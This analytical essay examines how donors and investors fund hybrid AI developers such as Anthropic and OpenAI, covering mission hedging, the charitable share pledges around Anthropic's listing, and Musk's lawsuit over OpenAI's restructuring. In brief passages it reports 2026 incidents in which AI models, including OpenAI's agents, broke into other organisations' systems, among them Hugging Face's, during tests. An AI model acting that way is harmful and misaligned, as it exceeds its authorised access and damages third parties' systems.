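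It is less clear that the sale made DeepMind careless. The company kept publishing safety research, and Google might have built similar models with its other researchers without buying DeepMind.

### Comparison with ordinary developers

Drift from a founding mission is an unfair measure for comparing hybrids with ordinary companies. Meta never promised to put humanity before its shareholders, so it cannot break that promise. A company that keeps half of its ambitious promises might still behave better than one that made none. Donors need to know how the companies treat risks now, regardless of what they first promised.

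The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades leading developers from A to F. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as how they assess risks, what they disclose, and how they plan to keep control of very capable systems. The panel relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Legal position | Grade, December 2025 |
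|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC partly controlled by a nonprofit | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary listed company | C |
| xAI | Ordinary company; formerly a PBC | D |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | D |

The two hybrids did better than Meta and xAI, which counts against the idea that a hybrid's mission is only a disguise. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, scored much closer to the hybrids than to Meta. The hybrids did best overall, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

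The index has several weaknesses for this purpose. It gives companies credit for publishing their policies, and hybrids may publish more because they need people to trust them. One indicator covers legal structure, so Anthropic and OpenAI gain some credit simply for being hybrids. The edition also predates the 2026 incidents in which models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Ordinary companies with less capable models had fewer chances to cause such an accident, or may have disclosed less.

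The institute also has ties to the companies. Tallinn, who co-founded it, owns shares in Anthropic, and Musk, an early donor, founded xAI. These ties could favor different companies, and the panel sets the grades, but the ties are still a reason not to treat the index as a neutral measurement.

Even accurate grades would not show what effect the legal form has. xAI began as a PBC and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported, so its low grade could suggest that founders who care less about safety give up the form more readily. Founders who care more about safety may also be more likely to choose a trust or a nonprofit parent. Anthropic might have earned the same C+ as an ordinary company with the same founders.

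The histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose that 70% of AI companies weaken their early commitments whatever their legal form. The chance that three companies chosen at random would all do so is about 34% (0.7³ = 0.343). Three examples would therefore be unsurprising even if critics had chosen them at random, which they did not. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors, and one of those is an ice cream company rather than an AI company.

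The cases also influenced one another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google and DeepMind to dominate AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not developing AI safely, and they designed their company with OpenAI's example in mind. A researcher who treats the three as independent cases would count some of the same people and mistakes more than once.

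## Where the returns go, and what they do to donors' judgement

By 2025 Tallinn defended investing in AI companies mainly by pointing to what he could do with the returns. An early shareholder who never influenced a company might still end up with far more money for safety work than they started with. But the returns help only if they reach that work in time, and if owning the shares doesn't make donors reluctant to fund things that could lower the share price.

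### Mission hedging

Charities that object to a company usually sell its shares, or keep them and ignore what the company does. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2016), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, argued that some of them should buy more. For example, a charity fighting climate change needs more money when people burn more oil. Oil companies may also earn more then, so owning their shares could give the charity more money when it needs it. Roth Tran called this mission hedging. A forum post, *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, extends the idea from foundations to anyone who wants to prevent a harmful activity.

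A donor who worries about rapid progress in AI could therefore buy shares in companies that would profit from it. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if AI advances fast.

| | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | Expected good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by a safety dollar | 3 | 1 | |
| $1 in a general fund becomes | $2 | $2 | 4 |
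| $1 in an AI share becomes | $3.50 | $0.50 | 5.5 |

The last column comes from

Fund: ½ × (2 × 3) + ½ × (2 × 1) = 4

AI share: ½ × (3.5 × 3) + ½ × (0.5 × 1) = 5.5

Both investments return $2 on average, so the AI share's advantage comes entirely from paying out at the right time. In general, if R is the return and V is the good done by a safety dollar, the expected good is

E(R × V) = E(R) × E(V) + Cov(R, V)

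The covariance, which measures how far R and V rise and fall together, is 1.5 for the AI share and zero for the fund.

The advantage disappears if money is less useful when AI advances fast, for example because there might be too little time to hire researchers and finish their work. If a dollar spent on safety were worth 1 in the fast future and 3 in the slow one, the AI share would be worth 2.5 to the donor, while the fund would still be worth 4.

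The donor also has to be able to sell. In the original example, the AI share beats the fund only if the donor can sell more than about 71% of the holding in time to use the money in the fast future. Shares in a private company may be too hard to sell in time, as Tallinn acknowledged.

Fast progress also doesn't guarantee that any one company will prosper. A price war or a stronger rival could leave its shares at $0.50 even as the technology advances quickly. If this happened in more than a third of the fast futures, the fund would be the better choice. In the published version of her paper, Roth Tran (2019) noted that risks specific to one company, which ordinary investors try to spread, can give a foundation a good hedge. But someone worried about AI in general would probably do better with shares in several AI companies.

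Mission hedging is a reason to own AI shares, but not to give an AI company money. A donor who buys shares from an existing holder gets the same hedge, and the payment goes to the seller. Tallinn and FTX bought new shares, so Anthropic received their money. At the listing, Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so most buyers still funded the company. Since then, anyone has been able to hedge by buying from other shareholders on the Nasdaq. Heavy buying may help Anthropic a little by raising the price at which it can issue more shares, but much less than paying for its computers directly would.

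Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", meaning those that fight a particular activity. A university has broader aims, and its need for money does not rise much with oil production. Coefficient Giving falls somewhere in between. It is a leading funder of AI safety, but about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities, which may need money just as badly if AI stalls.

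### What became of the early stakes

FTX's investment in Anthropic made a large profit, but none of it went to AI safety. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. That sum may not cover the whole stake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts Anthropic's value at around $20 billion in 2024, which would have made a 7.84% stake worth nearly $1.6 billion.

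The creditors had no reason to hold the shares for the sake of the cause. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck, gives the price of an Anthropic share in early 2024 as $3.00, adjusted for a later split. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports a closing price of $126.00 on 4 December 2026. If the estate got about $3.00 a share, the shares it sold for $884 million would have been worth some $37 billion that day.

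The first investors did far better. They paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, so anyone who had kept their shares had made about 485 times their money by 4 December.

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's early backers. A spokesperson said that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Donors cannot normally take back a gift to a nonprofit. However, the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has sold or spent.

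Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page, values the stake at $500 million when they moved it. This is weak evidence. The share price more than doubled during 2025. If the figure is right and the nonprofit sold nothing, the stake would have been worth between $4.5 billion and $11 billion on 4 December.

Much less is public about Tallinn's holdings. He says he spends his proceeds on AI safety, but he does not seem to have published how many Anthropic shares he owns or has sold, and there is no sign of a binding commitment to give them away. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so he has presumably had his return from that investment for years, but the amount is not public either.

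The size of Tallinn's Anthropic stake also affects when he can sell. Investors with more than 0.5% of the company face restrictions for up to a year after the listing, while those with smaller stakes can start selling in December 2026. At 26 cents a share, an investor would have needed to put in about $22 million in 2021 to own 0.5% now. Tallinn led a $124 million round, so his stake could be above or below 0.5%.

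### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's early donors received no shares, but the nonprofit they funded, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI has reportedly sought from investors, this stake would be worth $325 billion. The stake is more secure than any founder's promise to donate, because a charity already owns it. But OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the foundation cannot sell some on a stock exchange to fund grants.

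The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is about 0.3% of what its stake would be worth at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. Much of the money may have little to do with AI safety. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease.

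One critic thinks the foundation should give far more, and argues that it could donate $10 billion this year and double the amount in each of the next three years, because large global health charities already say they could use billions. It could also hire experienced grantmakers from other foundations and governments. The critic thinks people who promise to give away over $100 billion have a duty to begin at once.

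Another participant in the discussion replied that good data on what works are scarce, and that Open Philanthropy had needed years to learn how to give away $1 billion a year. Very large sums also attract fraud and weak projects. The participant was especially worried about spending billions on AI safety, where funders cannot easily tell good research from bad. The critic agreed that AI safety was harder than global health, but thought that some waste was better than a long delay.

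The foundation's wealth also gives its directors a conflict of interest. A committee of its board can halt the release of an unsafe OpenAI model. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 4%, the foundation would lose $13 billion on paper, or 13 times what it plans to spend this year. The directors might worry about the research and medical work the foundation could no longer fund, even though they would not lose their own money.

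### Promises made with Anthropic's shares

The largest promise comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have each pledged to give 80% of their personal shares to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share and about $170 billion on 4 December.

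However, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares at the listing for about $280 million, but this neither breaks nor fulfils his pledge because the pledge has no timetable.

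The founders could donate 98% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing and still command 50.1% of the general vote together. Each founder keeps a say in how their special share votes as long as they retain the other 2%.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $107 billion on 4 December, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* notes, so the shares have not yet left Anthropic's control. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start paying money out. When Anthropic announced the fund, Musk recommended giving the shares straight to the public.

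The board may add another 2% of Anthropic to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes writes that TechCrunch reported the baseline to be the listing price, which would put the first step near $124.50 a share. The shares closed above that level for the first time on 4 December. Another 2% would be worth roughly $43 billion at that day's price, but the board does not have to add it, and Anthropic has yet to publish the exact conditions.

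Employees can pledge shares too, and about half of them do. Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch estimated that, at around $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company's match would come to about $53 billion. The final amount depends on whether employees go through with their donations.

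Anthropic says all these pledges together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The published and estimated figures add up to nearly 18%, so Anthropic may have rounded up or counted other pledges.

Very little of this has reached a charity so far. The table values Anthropic's shares at the 4 December price.

| Source of money | Promised or set aside | Irrevocably in charitable hands | Known to have been spent |
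|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | About $170 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $107 billion | None announced | None announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company match | About $100 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | – | All of it; size undisclosed | Not public |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 26% of OpenAI, or $325 billion at the valuation it has sought | No public total; at least $1 billion planned for 2026 |
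| Anthropic's own cash | $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million to place fellows at nonprofits | No public total | First $500,000 of the Bay Area money |

Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The table leaves this out because it is political spending and not charity.

An irrevocable gift may still take years to do any good. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors give money now and recommend recipients later. Donors cannot take the money back, but they face no deadline for passing it on. The chief executive of Daffy, which runs such accounts, told the Associated Press that people in AI were already giving and that he expected them to give faster than earlier generations, though he has an interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis,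 a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency from these donors, but noted that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### When the shares can be sold

Lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders from selling shares too soon after a listing, determine when the shares behind most of this money can first be sold. The dates below come from *Anthropic Aktie* and from Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which used a slightly earlier version of the prospectus. The numbers are maximums, and nobody has to sell.

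| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by employees, directors and other non-founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million on each date |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | About 3 billion; founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings |
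| After the third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 at the latest | The rest of the founders' and largest investors' shares |

Before the last of these dates, the founders could therefore hand over at most about 36% of what they have pledged. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. After their first opportunities to sell, most will have to set the price, number of shares and date of each sale in advance, Mint reports, and many will then have to wait 60 days. These rules would make mission hedging less useful in a fast-moving emergency.

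Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, well below the listing price, and then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They rose further the next day.

TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders', at $156 billion, based on a share price of about $95. The same shares were worth about $121 billion at the low on 25 November and about $207 billion on 4 December. That rise of about $86 billion in nine days is roughly 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

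### How far safety work depends on share prices

By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Their fortune came mostly from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. AI safety funding therefore already depended to some extent on a technology company's success, though public sources do not show how much of their wealth is still in Meta shares.

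The next large donors are likely to depend on AI companies more directly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If these donors paid out 10% a year, charities would receive $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion a year. Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed the field's current funding.

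The Next Web argues that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. If the shares crash, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just when the case for checking them grows. Mission hedging implies the opposite, because the shares should fall when AI slows down and safety work becomes less urgent.

Either could be right, depending on why the shares fall. If models stop improving, donors will have less money but also less to worry about. If investors panic after a serious accident, or cheaper rivals take Anthropic's customers, the danger may be as great as before. Anthropic's share price rose by 70% in the nine days after 25 November, and it is hard to believe that the need for safety work rose as much. A hedge does not have to work from week to week, but charities pay salaries every month, so they cannot ignore these swings.

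One forum participant recalled that people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects when the movement's funding suddenly increased. Within months FTX had collapsed, the money was gone, and many more people were competing for grants. The participant did not claim that Anthropic was like FTX, but advised people not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions based on Anthropic's listing. A charity can reduce the risk of a sudden loss of funding by asking for several years' money upfront, or by asking donors to sell their shares before they make a large promise.

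A company with a high share price does not always have to rush, either. Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and on 30 November the shares rose by almost 16%. A later AktienCheck article, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), says investors saw the delay as a sign of strength. But global index funds had also begun to include Anthropic, and an analyst had predicted strong growth, so the delay may have contributed little to the rise.

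### Whose view of safety the money supports

Some people worry that donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic will share its ideas about safety. A critic on the EA Forum listed three of these ideas: that researchers can solve alignment, that building more advanced models helps them do it, and that technical research reduces the danger more than protest or strict regulation. The critic expected that if Anthropic's employees fund the field, they will pay for large numbers of researchers who work with AI companies and hardly anyone who wants to stop those companies. People who consider Anthropic as reckless as its rivals would get no support.

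Even without any corruption, Anthropic's staff will probably give to projects that fit their existing views, because people who thought the company was making the world worse would be less likely to work there. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and groups connected to effective altruism. The Public Benefit Fund cannot pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which also favours research over opposition, though Anthropic may have adopted the rule simply to keep the fund out of politics.

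Owning shares can influence a funder even when nobody there will profit personally. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of AI shares and is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign for stricter rules. If the campaign has a 10% chance of success, and success would cut the share price by 20%, the grant also carries an expected loss of $20 million on the shares. Moving a stake into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, does not remove this conflict if the nonprofit keeps the shares.

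In theory, a donor who believes in mission hedging should accept the loss, because rules that slow AI also make funding for AI safety less urgent. The foundation therefore loses money when it can best afford to. In practice, its staff may find it hard to approve a grant that could cost their other programmes $200 million.

Berger denies that Coefficient Giving speaks for one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor, though he acknowledged that many of Coefficient Giving's interests overlap with those of the OpenAI Foundation. He argued that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves, and that philanthropists can pay for guardrails sooner than governments can. On this view, money from technology fortunes is a stopgap until regulators are ready. He did not say how Coefficient Giving would handle a grant that threatened the value of AI shares.

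Other replies accept much of the criticism. One writer who welcomed the new money agreed that it would go overwhelmingly to technical research, but thought this research was still worth funding and that other donors should respond by supporting political advocacy. A private individual can fund lobbying or controversial campaigns that a foundation can't support, or that it avoids to protect its reputation. Coefficient Giving has also asked for more independent funders. It estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants on AI safety.

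The writer also pointed out that very few people decide who gets the money. By one estimate, 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Three of them, at Coefficient Giving, handled more than $140 million in technical grants in 2025. If thousands of newly rich employees ask the same few advisers where to give, they may fund a narrow range of work, whichever company their money came from.

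### Funding work that AI companies oppose

A funder shows its independence most clearly when it pays for something that an AI company dislikes. The Next Web mentions Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

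The investigation was awkward for OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited the investigators. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic, so a donor with Anthropic shares has little reason to protect it. It would be a harder test if an Anthropic shareholder funded an investigation of Anthropic against the company's wishes.

Tallinn comes closest to passing such a test, because he owned Anthropic shares in 2023 when his Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a pause could have reduced the value of those shares. But the letter had no legal force, and Anthropic only declined to sign it, which is not the same as opposing a pause.

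Opposition to Anthropic has continued since then. In the week of the listing, an open letter urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Hindustan Times does not say whether any large donor supported the letter or the protests.

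Even if funders with AI shares never paid for such campaigns, that would not prove the shares had influenced them. Coefficient Giving already avoided some controversial political work before Anthropic's listing, and US law bars Good Ventures, as a private foundation, from paying for election campaigns. Comparing similar funders with and without AI shares would give better evidence, as would the proposals each had turned down, though foundations rarely publish these.

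## What donors can require and enforce

US tax law already requires private foundations to do some of what critics want from AI donors, such as vetting a recipient in advance and tracking how it uses the money. But most of Anthropic's early money did not come from foundations. An FTX subsidiary alone supplied 71% of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds.

### The rules for foundations

A private foundation that wants to count a purchase of shares as charitable spending must make it a program-related investment. The purchase has to pass three tests:

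- Its main purpose is charitable.
- Neither income nor growth in value is a significant purpose.
- The foundation is not using it to influence legislation or elections.

To pass the first test, the foundation must show that the investment significantly advances its charitable work and that it would not have bought the shares without that benefit. The second test depends partly on whether investors seeking only profit would have bought on the same terms. A foundation investing in Anthropic's first round would have had a good case if Midha is right about the refusals, and a weaker one if Tallinn is right that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. A large profit does not by itself disqualify an investment, so the later 485-fold return would not have ruled this one out.

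Tallinn's later policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety would fail the second test, because he invests partly for the return. Mission hedging would fail it too. A foundation can still do either with its endowment, but it must invest prudently and cannot count the investment towards its yearly payout.

| Rule | What it means for a foundation that funds a company | Initial penalty |
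|---|---|---|
| Prudent investment | It may not risk its charitable work on reckless investments; program-related investments are exempt | 10% of the sum for each year |
| Expenditure responsibility | It must investigate the company, sign an agreement on how the company will use the money, collect reports and report to the tax authorities | 20% of the sum |
| Self-dealing | It may not trade with its insiders, lend to them or let them use its assets, even on fair terms | 10% of the sum for each year, which the insider pays |
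| Private benefit | Any gain to the company's owners must be incidental to the charitable purpose | Possible loss of tax exemption |

A foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility when it makes a grant to a company or a program-related investment in one. A foundation that gave to OpenAI in 2017 did not have to do this, because OpenAI was a public charity, but it would have had to for a grant to Anthropic.

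The self-dealing rules would not have covered the personal ties behind the 2017 grant either. They count spouses, ancestors and descendants as family, but not siblings, housemates or a fiancée's brother. They also don't apply to a grant to a public charity. Open Philanthropy therefore disclosed more about those ties than the rules required.

None of these duties bind people who invest their own money. Tallinn, Moskovitz and companies such as FTX's Clifton Bay could buy Anthropic shares for any reason, without asking for reports. Donors who want similar safeguards have to negotiate them.

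### Musk's claims and OpenAI's defence

Musk funded OpenAI's nonprofit without negotiating conditions on his donations. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, in federal court, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by turning the nonprofit into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. He also demanded up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, puts the figure at up to $180 billion. The lower figure is about 3,500 times the $38 million he gave.

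Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI began with 26 claims, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, and he dropped his claim that the founders had made an implied contract with him. The case came to depend largely on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use property for a charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had strongly indicated she would be inclined to block OpenAI's conversion if the gifts had created such a trust.

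In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts had carried no conditions. It said he had supported its general purposes, as any donor does, and had not objected to its tax filings, which he could read and which reported no restricted gifts. The closest he came to setting a condition was wanting four Tesla cars to go to four particular employees, and OpenAI gave them the cars.

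OpenAI also argued that Musk had not in law given it any cash. He had paid two donor-advised funds and a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption. These organisations took control of the money and later passed it on. Musk had received his tax benefits when he gave up that control, so OpenAI said he no longer had any legal interest in how it used the money. His time, advice and reputation did not support his claim either, because a trust needs property.

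The judge denied the motion in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported that claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust could go to trial. OpenAI's argument about donors' rights did not block these claims, even though Musk had no written conditions to show.

### A verdict about the time limit

Nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and reached a verdict on 18 May 2026 after deliberating for two hours or less. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, who accepted the verdict the same day.

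The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form began with the time limits and that jurors who found a claim late did not consider its merits. They never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself, or whether Microsoft had helped. People are therefore mistaken to cite the verdict as approval of OpenAI's restructuring or the lawsuit as proof that OpenAI betrayed its donors.

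Musk would have had to show that the harm came after August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The first cut-off date is three years before he sued, and the second is two years before.

OpenAI had argued that Musk knew enough much earlier. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Musk told the court that suspecting a theft is different from seeing one happen. The Daily Journal reports that the judge had let this dispute go to trial because Musk offered a different timeline.

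In California, the time limit for a fraud claim starts when a donor learns something that ought to make them suspicious, even if they have no proof. If a company drifts from its mission gradually, the limit may expire before the donor has enough evidence to sue. For a donor who objected to the creation of OpenAI's capped-profit company, a three-year limit would probably have expired in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

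Musk promised to appeal, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality". The day after the verdict, he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he could not normally appeal while other parts of the case were open. According to Mondaq's account, which covers events up to 10 August 2026, the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. Some reports of an appeal that summer concern a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

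Musk's chances on appeal are hard to predict. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. But the law professor Shari Diamond says in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Even a successful appeal might only send the case back for a decision on the merits.

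Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still open. The judge has doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce, and she has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

### Why donors usually cannot sue

A gift to a charity is supposed to benefit the public, and no single member of the public has a special claim to it. Courts therefore normally leave enforcement to the state attorney general. If every donor could sue, a charity might spend much of its money on lawyers, and some donors would have motives of their own. Musk, for instance, owned a competitor of OpenAI.

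In its motion, OpenAI relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, which it read as limiting such suits to people with a definite interest in the charity's property. These people include trustees, beneficiaries and anyone with a right to get the property back. A California statute also lets current directors and officers sue, along with anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and his application for authorisation failed. OpenAI also argued that the statute did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation.

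A donor who resigns from a board in protest can therefore lose the right to sue just when they might want it. Karnofsky was still a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, so he would have been better placed than Musk to challenge it.

Before the trial, the judge had been more generous to donors, letting Musk proceed as a "settlor", the person who creates a trust, under an influential summary of American trust law. OpenAI replied that California courts had never adopted that rule, and that it covered only gifts for a specific purpose. Because the case was decided on the time limit for suing, donors still cannot be sure which view would prevail.

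The usual system for enforcing a charity's obligations works only if attorneys general act. They set conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but they have many other charities to watch. Their agreement with OpenAI also made a private remedy less likely. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials.

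### Terms a donor could write in advance

The safest way for a donor to gain the right to sue is to write it into the grant agreement. OpenAI's motion discusses a case in which a donor's contract with UCLA's fundraising foundation required the foundation to return the gift if it broke the terms. The court accepted that such a donor could sue. A donor whose agreement said only "for safety research", with no right to get the money back, would have a weaker case for being allowed to sue.

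A restricted gift can also fail to increase spending on its purpose. Suppose a lab would spend $12 million on safety anyway, and a donor gives it $10 million for safety alone. The lab can use the gift for work it had already planned, move $10 million of its own money to building models, and still comply with the restriction. To prevent this, the donor needs the lab to agree to spend $22 million on safety.

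In 2019, a restriction might have reserved the last $10 million of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI for safety work. It would not have prevented OpenAI from creating its capped-profit company, since Microsoft invested a hundred times as much that year. Donors also could not have recovered much of their earlier money, because OpenAI had spent nearly all of it by the end of 2018.

A convertible grant would have given charity a larger share of OpenAI's later success. It starts as a gift, but if the recipient creates a company and sells shares, the grant converts into shares at the price investors pay. A separate charity would hold the shares, because giving them to the donor could turn the gift into a private investment and put the tax deduction at risk.

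At a hypothetical 2019 valuation of $2 billion for the new company, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have become a 1.5% stake. If all donors in OpenAI's first four years had used the same term, their combined $130.5 million would have become about 6.5%. Later share issues would have diluted both stakes. Under the original hundredfold cap, the $30 million could have returned at most $3 billion.

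This would have moved some money to a charity that OpenAI's board did not control, and given the donor a contract to enforce. It would probably not have changed how OpenAI behaved, since a 1.5% stake gives its holder little influence. The charity would also have had a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow, which it would not have had with an ordinary grant. Requiring the charity to sell its shares on a fixed schedule would reduce this problem.

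Open Philanthropy got a board seat, but its public description of the partnership did not include a veto. The agreement could have required the donor's consent before OpenAI took on investors or changed its purpose. The donor should hold that right separately from the seat, because a director must act for the charity, not for whoever appointed them. The right should also outlast the payments.

A veto would have changed nothing in 2019 if Karnofsky supported the capped-profit company, but if he had doubts, he could have used it to bargain for a lower cap, such as ten times the investment instead of a hundred. In November 2023, staff and Microsoft defeated the board even though it had the legal power it needed, and they might have defeated one donor's veto too.

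Donors can also limit their share of a recipient's budget, so that the recipient can survive if one of them leaves. A 20% limit would have let Open Philanthropy give OpenAI about $5.7 million in 2017, when the nonprofit spent $28.7 million, and just over $10 million in 2018. Musk's $20 million a year would have exceeded the limit in both years. The limit would have made OpenAI less vulnerable to his departure, but only if it had found other donors. Since it struggled to find them in 2018, it would more likely have been smaller by 2019 or have looked for investors earlier. Giving a smaller share of the budget also leaves a donor with less power to demand the other terms.

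Founders might have refused these terms in 2017. But OpenAI was nearly out of money by the end of 2018, so a funder offering to renew its support could have asked for a lot. Anthropic's first investors may have had a similar opportunity, if Midha is right about how many firms declined to invest.

### Proposals for more disclosure

The 2022 comment *Suspicion of Anthropic Silent Shadow (AKA “Sass” or “Sassy”)*, which used Anthropic as an example of the risk, made two proposals that need no contract. People who received money or interest from effective altruists for AI projects would say frankly what they were doing, and an endowed fund would pay someone to find out what was going on. The commenter thought it was too late to stop this kind of funding, and that neither proposal had to be hostile to the companies.

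Being frank takes little effort, but people have less reason to do it when they have more to hide. Funders could therefore ask every recipient the same questions and publish the answers. The questions might include who owns the organisation, who can change its purpose, and whether its founders are considering a for-profit company. OpenAI's founders were already considering one in 2017, so an honest answer to the last question could have been useful to Open Philanthropy's readers.

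A paid observer could check the answers. At $300,000 a year, ten years of work would cost $3 million, or about 0.4% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Paying for all ten years at the start would matter more than the amount, because an observer who had to ask AI shareholders for a new grant each year might become cautious. The observer would also need access to the company, because an outsider can compare public statements and tax filings but wouldn't know whether a board was ignoring its safety specialists. Investors could make that access a condition of their money, as long as the observer could publish without the company's approval.

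Tallinn's critic wanted investors to publish their concerns before buying shares. This would warn possible recruits and give outsiders a dated record of what each investor expected. The main drawback is that founders may prefer investors who keep quiet.

If a donor publishes doubts about a charity, the charity's lawyers may later quote them as proof that the time limit for suing had already started. OpenAI used Musk's testimony about his early suspicions in this way. Donors should still be open about their worries, but they should also put their conditions in a contract and ask the recipient to notify them of any change of structure, so that both sides know when a dispute began.

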